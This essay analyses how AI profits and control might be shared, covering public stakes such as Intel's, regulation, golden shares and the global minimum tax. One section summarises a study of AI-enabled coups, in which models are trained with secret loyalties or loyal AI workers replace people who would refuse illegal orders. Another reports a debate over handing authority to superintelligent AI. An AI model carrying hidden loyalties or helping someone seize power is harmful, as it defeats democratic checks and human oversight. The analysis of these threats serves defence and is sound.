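The companies could answer the objection better by making their promises harder to break. Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares yet, and the restriction could last until November 2027. After that, they could irrevocably transfer the promised shares and their voting rights to independent charities, which could still spend the money slowly. Until they do, a government that counted on the pledge when setting its taxes would be relying on the seven founders to keep it.

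## Public control over what AI systems do

Anthropic's founders could give away all the stock they have pledged and still control the company. Most of the other proposals would also give the income from AI to somebody else but leave the same people to decide when to release a model, who may use it and how much testing it gets.

Suppose an AI company has a new model ready and expects a profit of $10 billion this year, all of which it will pay to shareholders. Another six months of safety tests would reduce that profit by $2 billion, so the directors decide to skip them.

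If the public owns 20% of the company in non-voting shares, it receives $2 billion, but the company still releases the untested model. If the public owns no shares but the law requires the tests, the company delays the release by six months. If the public owns the shares and the law also requires the tests, the delay costs the public $400 million, which gives the government a small reason to repeal the law.

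The US government has already intervened in an AI company's decisions without owning shares in it. In June 2026 it made Anthropic take its Fable model offline.

### Five ways to arrange control

| Arrangement | Who decides on release, use and safety | How fast | Who can remove them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private company under regulation | The company, within limits that a regulator enforces | Emergency orders take days, new laws often take years | Voting shareholders remove directors, and voters remove the government |
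| Minority public stake without votes | The company | As fast as the company likes | Other shareholders |
| Public stake with votes and board seats | A board that includes public directors | At the pace of board meetings, unless the board is split | Each group of shareholders removes its own directors |
| Special share with a veto | The company, but a minister can stop certain actions | A veto can take effect at once | Shareholders remove directors, and voters remove the government |
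| Full state ownership | A minister or public agency | Fast, unless the legislature has to approve money | Voters, if elections still work |

**Regulation** can be narrow or broad. Amodei says Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now wants rules closer to aviation regulation, with independent testers examining the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published similar proposals, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

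Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, thinks release is the wrong time to check a model. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she argues that companies will press for quick approval because they want to launch, and that a model can leak or be misused inside a company before release. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. This looks like the better design, because some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can ever safely release certain internal models, and a check at release would miss models that stay internal.

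The order against Fable came quickly, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe such actions as unpredictable and opaque. Legislation is more open but much slower. Amodei warns that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress can take to act.

**Board seats** let the public hear about a company's plans before it carries them out, and argue for different ones. Senator Sanders's bill would give these seats to a public commission that Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare with the Federal Reserve. Independence like the Federal Reserve's would protect the commission from a president who wanted to use AI companies for political ends, but it would also make the commissioners harder for voters to remove.

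**A special share**, often called a golden share, lets its holder veto a specified list of company decisions. The US government obtained one in US Steel when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker in 2025. Lincicome (2026) reports in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that the Trump administration used it to stop US Steel from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. A similar share in an AI company could let a government veto model releases or the sale of the company's technology abroad.

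A veto can stop a dangerous release, but it can't make a company do better research or offer its model to hospitals. A government may also use a veto for purposes other than the one that justified it. The government justified its US Steel share on national security grounds, then used it to keep a plant open. A minister with a veto over AI releases might similarly use it to protect jobs or punish a critic.

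Full state ownership gives a government the most control over a company. A government can instead build its own AI, as Switzerland's public universities did when they released the Apertus model in 2025. This gives people an alternative with different rules, but it doesn't change what private companies do, and competing with them would be very expensive.

### The Intel stake

The chipmaker Intel is the best-documented recent case of a minority stake. In August 2025 the US government agreed to release about $8.9 billion that Intel had already been awarded, mostly under a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. In return the government took 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company.

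Intel described the government's stake as passive ownership, with no board seat and no right to inside information. The shares do carry votes, but Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its official notice to investors, says the government must vote as Intel's board recommends. The only exceptions are proposals that would break the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under it, or damage Intel's relationship with the government.

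The stake therefore strengthens the existing directors. If every shareholder votes and the government uses its 10% stake to back the board, opponents need about 56% of the remaining votes to win.

The government also gave up some control over Intel's conduct, because the new agreement ended most of Intel's obligations under the conditions of the original grants. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, calls the result permanent capital "with no strings attached". A letter to the commerce secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), complained that the deal had no safeguards for workers or taxpayers. In return for dropping the conditions, the public got a claim on Intel's profits, and by July 2026 the shares were worth about five times what the government had paid.

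One term does give Intel a strong reason to keep its factories, without the government needing a vote or a board seat. If Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. At a market price of $100, it would get about $24 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, mostly at the expense of the other shareholders.

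Court documents suggest that the government had considerable influence over Intel before it owned any of the company. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes of a call with a Commerce Department lawyer, who warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He acknowledged that the board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. Earlier that month, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, yet the directors approved the deal two days later.

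An Intel shareholder is suing, alleging that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the company negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the money. A federal judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. In *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), a senior defence official until 2025, welcomes the lawsuit because Congress has not challenged the government's reading of the law.

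### When the regulator is also an owner

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *When Washington Buys Intel, It Owns You Too* asks whose interests will win when regulators write rules for Intel's competitors.

Taxes give the government an interest in company profits, but owning shares in one company gives it a reason to favour that company over its rivals. Suppose Intel and an American rival compete for a contract that will earn the winner $1 billion in profit. At a tax rate of 21%, the government collects $210 million whoever wins. If it also owns 10% of Intel, an Intel win is worth another $79 million to it, which is 10% of the profit after tax.

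A fund that owned half of every large AI company would have no reason to favour one over another, but strict rules would cost the public more than they do now. A safety rule that cut the industry's profits by $10 billion would currently cost the government about $2.1 billion in tax. With the fund, the public would lose about $6 billion in total. Private owners would lose about $4 billion instead of $7.9 billion, so they would have less reason to lobby against the rule. Whether the public's larger loss or the weaker lobbying had more effect would depend on whether regulators cared about the fund's income.

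Some evidence suggests that the Trump administration has favoured Intel. Lincicome cites reports that when Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and his commerce secretary pressed him to have chips made in Intel's factories. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel. Nvidia and SpaceX also announced partnerships with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

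It is hard to tell how much the shares had to do with this. Cook appeared with Trump at the White House on 6 August, more than two weeks before the Intel agreement. If that was the visit in question, the pressure began before the government owned any of Intel. Officials also had military reasons for wanting advanced chips made in the United States, and might have pushed Intel's customers even without the shares.

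General Motors is an older test of government ownership. The US government took a majority stake in the carmaker during the financial crisis and has since sold it, according to Investing.com's *Intel*. In 2010, while the government still owned most of GM, the federal car safety agency fined Toyota a record $16.4 million for reporting a defect late. That same year, the agency decided not to investigate airbags that had failed to inflate in some GM cars. The cause turned out to be a faulty ignition switch, which GM eventually linked to 124 deaths.

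This looks like a regulator protecting its own investment, but an agency with no financial interest could have made the same mistakes. The agency had made the same decision about the airbags in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and Toyota later admitted misleading customers about safety. Still, nobody outside the agency could be sure of its motives, and people would have the same doubt if a government approved a risky model from an AI company it partly owned.

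### The argument over public stakes

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes most directly in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They argue that the real issue is whether the public gets a meaningful say while a few companies use AI to remake work and public debate. They point out that European and Asian governments commonly own parts of important companies, and they credit public ownership with limiting offshoring at companies including Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel.

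They don't defend how the Trump administration acquired its stakes, because the public had almost no part in the decision. Jacobin similarly wants the public to control AI as well as share its profits. Intel's agreement gives neither of them what they want, because the government has to vote its shares with the board, so the public gains no say in the company.

Lincicome, who works at the Cato Institute, wants Congress to make the government sell its stakes. He counts 31 deals by three agencies under doubtful legal authority, with no vote in Congress on any of them. His main objections are:

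- Investors may put money into companies with political connections rather than good prospects, and the government's backing for one company makes its rivals look riskier.
- Officials or their relatives may benefit. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm has invested in one of the companies that received support.
- The government may favour its own companies as a customer. The rocket-motor maker L3Harris won two large missile contracts three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its business.
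- The public's gain is only on paper until the government sells, and nearly all of it comes from Intel.

The missile contracts are weak evidence, because a government that wants more missiles has good reason both to invest in a rocket-motor factory and to buy from it. The complaint about relatives is more serious, and would apply even more to AI companies worth over $1 trillion.

Both sides object to deals that officials make in private. A law could set out what the government may buy, how it would vote its shares and when it must sell. That would answer much of Lincicome's complaint about legality and give Wilkins and Tucker the debate they want. It wouldn't settle whether politicians make good directors. Volkswagen's owners may have protected German jobs, but that takes different skills from judging whether an AI model is safe.

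### Power in a company and power in a state

In 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem" after the risk to human survival, according to Fortune (2026). Giving that control to a government instead could create a worse problem.

Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. They think the likeliest people to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they describe three ways AI could help them:

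- **Loyal workers.** AI systems that obeyed one leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup.
- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody who helps to build a model could train it to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If the army then used that model, its builder could turn the army's own systems against the government.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best AI for planning, hacking or weapons design to themselves.

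The head of an AI company would be well placed to use the second and third. They could know about a new ability months before anyone else and direct thousands of copies of a model without telling the board. But because a company has no army, they would have to build one in secret, corrupt the military's systems or work with somebody in government. Until one of these succeeded, the police could still arrest them.

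A president trying to seize power would already have legal authority over the army and the police. Most would-be dictators in democracies have failed because other people refused to follow illegal orders, and AI systems loyal to the president could remove that obstacle. Nobody outside the state would have the force to arrest the president.

A government is therefore more dangerous than a private company with equally capable AI. But governments usually start with more outside checks, such as elections, courts and a free press, while a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore every other shareholder. Davidson and colleagues recommend that countries avoid a single central AI project unless other risks make it necessary, and that any such project include protections against a coup. This counts against both full state ownership and letting one private company get far ahead.

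Amodei similarly concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control. He would have courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and would ban the weapons' use inside the country. He also wants anyone facing legal action by the government to have AI at least as capable as the government's.

He recommends regulation and more internal separation of power for companies, and gives Anthropic's own trust as an example. That example is weak because the founders and staff can apparently overrule the trust. Davidson and colleagues propose more demanding measures, including outside audits for secret loyalties and sharing powerful abilities with several independent groups.

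Regulating several private companies protects best against both dangers, provided that the regulator can see what happens inside them. The government controls the army, while the companies control the most capable AI. This separation is only partial, because the government can buy AI for its army from the companies it regulates, and it could make a company obey through an emergency power to take its model offline.

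### Should people ever hand decisions to AI?

All five arrangements assume that people make the decisions. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly over whether people should continue to make them.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people), and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles a common argument for self-driving cars, that if AI prevents more deaths than human judgment does, more people will die if we insist on human judgment.

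The companies and their leaders gave these positions:

- **Anthropic** said that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even at some cost in efficiency or security.
- **OpenAI's** Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". He said people should stay in control even as the systems become more capable.
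- **Meta's** AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay" with handing society over to AI.
- **Microsoft's** AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.
- **SpaceX's** Elon Musk repeated his prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI. He also supports linking human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

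Amodei's earlier remarks explain some of the disagreement. In February he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said there are many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described, as one of several possibilities, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources among people, a much larger role than driving a car.

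In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he replied that the Axios report confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of using phrases about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

He has a point about the products, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Amodei himself wants people to keep supervising AI that builds the next generation of AI, because its abilities could otherwise grow faster than anyone could control.

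However, the distinction between governing and completing a task may be hard to maintain. Suppose a city council lets an AI system run the electricity grid. The system is completing a task, and the council can vote to switch it off. Ten years later, the engineers who knew how to run the grid have retired, and switching the system off would black out the city. The council still has the legal power to switch it off, but can't use that power unless the city has kept paying people who could take over.

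## People outside the countries where AI companies are based

Most proposals for sharing AI wealth would pay only the citizens of one country, usually the United States. Suppose a bank replaces its call centre staff in Nairobi with an American AI system. Senator Sanders's proposed fund would give every American a small share of the AI company's profit, but the staff who lost their jobs would receive nothing from it.

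Sharing the fund with the whole world wouldn't help them much either. Its $350 billion a year would pay about $1,030 to each American, but only about $43 to each of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 12 cents a day. Even if all of it went to the poorest tenth of the world, each person would get only about $427 a year. What poor countries can earn for themselves therefore matters much more than a dividend of this size.

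### The end of catch-up growth

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' underused labour. A poor country can make its workers much more productive by importing existing machines and methods, while a rich country needs new technology to grow.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe how East Asian countries developed by exporting manufactured goods. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its comparative advantage was in growing rice. South Korea rejected the advice and, like its neighbours, began by exporting cheap manufactured goods, then moved on to more complex ones. The exports brought jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and experience of modern production.

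Automation could close this route. If a machine in Ohio can sew a shirt for less than a worker in Bangladesh, a company has less reason to put the factory in Bangladesh. And once a company has developed a machine to replace expensive workers in rich countries, it can often sell the machine everywhere at low cost.

Low wages could protect some jobs for a while, but the cost of automation would limit how far those wages could rise. Suppose a factory worker earns $2 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs $10 an hour. Her pay can rise fivefold before the factory has a reason to replace her. If the machine's cost falls to $3 an hour, her pay can rise by only half.

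Trammell and Patel conclude that under full automation, countries' incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person, another has $10,000, and both amounts grow by 10% a year. After 25 years, the poorer country has about $108,000 per person and the richer one has nearly $2.2 million, still 20 times as much.

Some countries could become poorer in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a crowded country with little farmland, which exports manufactured goods and imports food. If machines make those goods more cheaply, wages could fall below the cost of staying alive. A government can normally tax the winners from new technology to compensate the losers, but in this case the winners live abroad.

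### Who might still gain

Countries with cheap energy have an advantage. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the region's oil, not its workers. Minerals and empty land could become more valuable too, since robot factories wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

All natural resources together earn only about 5% of the world's income. That is still about $6 trillion a year, which could make a few small countries very rich. It couldn't support most poor countries, which own only part of their natural resources. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example. AI could also reduce demand for some resources by helping companies use them more efficiently.

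More optimistic economists answer that earlier inventions, such as the car, destroyed some jobs but created more. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that nothing guarantees AI will do the same. They see other ways for poor countries to grow, including better farming, tourism, and health care for foreign patients and retired people. They also suggested labelling images for AI systems and running call centres, which now look like a poor choice, but warned that companies might easily automate services they can outsource.

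The argument is also weaker if automation stops partway, as Albrecht thinks it might. If workers still earned 30% of the world's income, cheap labour would have some value, and poor countries might catch up slowly instead of not at all.

### Why countries undercut each other

A country that attracts data centres or robot factories could try to support itself by taxing them, but the owners can build the next ones elsewhere. People care much less about which country their capital is in than about which country they live in.

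Suppose two countries, East and West, each host data centres that earn $100 billion a year in profit. For each percentage point that one country's tax rate is below the other's, 5% of all the data centres move there.

| Tax in East | Tax in West | East collects | West collects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 25% | 30% | $37.5 billion | $15 billion |
| 25% | 25% | $25 billion | $25 billion |
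| 20% | 25% | $30 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 10% | 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion |

East gains $7.5 billion by cutting its tax to 25%. West can then raise its revenue from $15 billion to $25 billion by doing the same. Both now collect less than they did at the start, but each would still gain by cutting again. The cuts stop at 10%, where a further cut would reduce a country's own revenue. If twice as much capital moved for each percentage point, they would stop at 5%.

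Large countries can sometimes force small ones to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel think such threats work because tax havens have few workers and therefore small economies. If machines could multiply without workers, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Owners might also put machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

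### The global minimum tax

The main attempt to stop this race is a minimum tax on large companies. More than 135 countries agreed on a 15% rate in OECD-led talks in 2021 (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). In the example above, this would stop the race at 15%, and each country would collect $15 billion instead of $10 billion.

Suppose a French AI company reports $1 billion of profit on an island that taxes it at 5%. The island collects $50 million, which leaves $100 million to reach the minimum:

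1. The island can collect the $100 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, France can collect it, because the parent company is French.
3. If France doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can.

The company then gains little by using the island, and the island has no reason to leave the money for France. But the rules exempt profit equal to a small share of the value of wages and equipment, eventually 5%. At that rate, a company with $10 billion of data centres on the island could keep $500 million of profit out of the top-up.

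American companies have a partial exemption. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed that US law already taxed these companies' profits enough, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The wider group of 147 countries adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026. The accounting firm RSM notes that the exemption applies to financial years from 2026, and that only the United States qualified when it was announced.

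If the company in the example were American, the island could still collect the $100 million, but no other country could use the minimum tax to collect it. The United States might collect some of it under its own rules for taxing foreign profits. Another accounting firm, Grant Thornton, points out that American companies still face the full rules for 2024 and 2025.

The exemption also stops other countries from topping up the tax on profits that American companies earn at home. That could matter for a company like Alphabet, whose effective federal tax rate Ramzanali estimates at 7.9%, though the minimum tax measures profit differently. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer the weakened tax to no minimum tax.

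The tax now raises substantial revenue for some countries. Ireland expects €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term from companies with revenue above €750 million, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Next year's figure is about €900 per person in Ireland.

Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect windfalls too. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) asks whether countries will now compete through regulation and tax incentives instead of low tax rates. A haven that collected the 15% minimum tax and returned most of it as subsidies would be almost as attractive to companies as before.

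The global minimum tax works best on AI profits that a large company reports in a low-tax country with its own top-up tax. It collects nothing from a company without profits, such as OpenAI, and it doesn't apply to founders' unsold shares. It also doesn't let Kenya tax an AI company just for selling to a bank in Nairobi. Another part of the 2021 deal would have let customers' countries tax part of the profits of the largest companies, but it stalled. Governments have since asked the OECD to plan more work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

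### Proposals to share across borders

| Proposal | Who supports it | Standing in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global tax on capital | Piketty, Trammell and Patel | No agreement |
| International fund or basic income | Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a worldwide basic income | Still an idea |
| Windfall clause that pays worldwide | O'Keefe and colleagues | No company appears to have signed one |
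| Taxes where people use AI | African governments, among others | UN negotiations run until 2027 |
| Cheap or free access | Korinek and Stiglitz | Partly available through open-weight models |

**A global tax on capital** would stop countries from undercutting each other's tax rates. Trammell and Patel think that designing one that lasts could become "the world's most pressing problem". They hope AI could help by catching countries that break the agreement. But if each country kept the revenue it collected, most of it would stay in rich countries. Sharing it with poorer countries would need a second agreement, which they consider even more utopian.

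Governments have taken only small steps towards such a tax. G20 leaders agreed in 2024 to cooperate on taxing very rich people, but set no rate. A draft UN tax treaty has an article on the subject. *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), from Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups, reports that more than 100 organisations want the article turned into something countries can apply.

**An international fund** would depend heavily on the United States, because the most valuable AI companies are American. If Congress gave a tenth of the payout from Sanders's fund to the poorest tenth of the world, each American would lose about $103 a year and each recipient would gain about $43. Jacobin calls for humanity as a whole to own AI, but the Sanders tax it supports would benefit only Americans.

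Korinek and Stiglitz want any "universal" basic income to cover everyone in the world. They acknowledge that no system exists for such transfers and that governments mostly look after their own citizens. They argue that rich countries should share some of the gains from AI because poor countries might otherwise turn against global trade. Under this argument, rich countries would have less reason to share if they no longer needed poor countries' goods or workers.

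A windfall clause would need no treaty, but it would pay out very little at today's profits.

### Taxing AI where people use it

Governments are working most on taxing companies in the countries where their customers live. In 2022 the African Group, a bloc of 54 countries led by Nigeria, proposed the resolution that led to talks on a UN tax treaty. The resolution drew on a decade of campaigning. Tax abuse costs lower-income countries an estimated $47 billion a year, equal to 49% of their public health budgets, according to Bajpai.

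A draft agreement from July 2026 would let countries tax payments to foreign companies for automated digital services. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) lists cloud computing and search engines as examples. It doesn't mention AI, but the definition covers internet services that need very little human involvement, which seems to include AI models.

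Suppose Kenyan businesses pay an AI company $100 million a year. A 10% tax on those payments would raise $10 million, even if the company made a loss. The draft would also let the company choose to be taxed on its profit instead, but it doesn't yet give a precise formula for this. In an existing UN model treaty, described by the research centre ICTD, the taxable profit is 30% of local revenue multiplied by the company's profit margin. If the margin were 20%, Kenya could tax $6 million of profit. A 30% tax rate would then raise $1.8 million, but Kenya would collect nothing if the company made a loss.

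In its *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026), the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business group, objects that if a country taxes payments to foreign companies, the companies may charge local customers more to cover the tax. If the AI company insisted on receiving its full $100 million after tax, Kenyan businesses would have to pay about $111 million. The extra $11 million would go to the Kenyan government, but it would come from Kenyan businesses rather than the company's owners.

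The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, wants the agreement to cover all cross-border services (*SC Inputs on Workstream II on Taxation of Services*, 2026). But negotiators haven't yet set the maximum tax rates or decided whether the agreement would override existing tax treaties. Those treaties cover more than 80% of cross-border services worldwide, but only 11% of the services that low-income countries import. The poorest countries are therefore often already free to tax payments for the services they import.

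Countries that want to tax American digital companies also risk tariffs. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). More than a dozen countries already have digital services taxes. A country that exports $1 billion of goods to the United States could lose far more from the tariff than it would raise from a $10 million tax. It is unclear whether Trump could carry out the threat, since the Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier tariffs in February.

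The United States was one of eight countries that voted against the terms for the UN talks. It has since left the talks and intends to reject the result. The draft would apply to residents of countries that join, so it might not cover an American company selling directly from the United States, though it could cover that company's subsidiary in a member country.

Negotiators of the UN tax convention are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December and plan to submit a final text to the UN General Assembly in September 2027. *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, reports that a revised draft of the main treaty, published on 16 November, still leaves several of the most important questions unresolved.

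Even a successful agreement would send more money to countries that spend more on AI. Under a formula based on sales, a country that provided 1% of a company's sales could tax roughly 1% of the company's worldwide profit. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that such a formula may put developing countries at a disadvantage.

### Sharing the technology

Poor countries could also receive cheap or free AI. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest weaker patent rules for these countries, since inventors earn most of their money in rich countries and would lose little. Drug companies already sell some life-saving medicines to the poorest countries at large discounts. Publicly funded researchers could give their work away. Open-weight models already let people use AI without paying its developer, though users still need computers and electricity.

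AI advice based on local soil and weather could help a Kenyan farmer grow more maize next year. If robots later grew maize so cheaply that she could not live on what her crop sold for, even with that advice, she would need valuable land, machines of her own, or payments from somebody who owned them.
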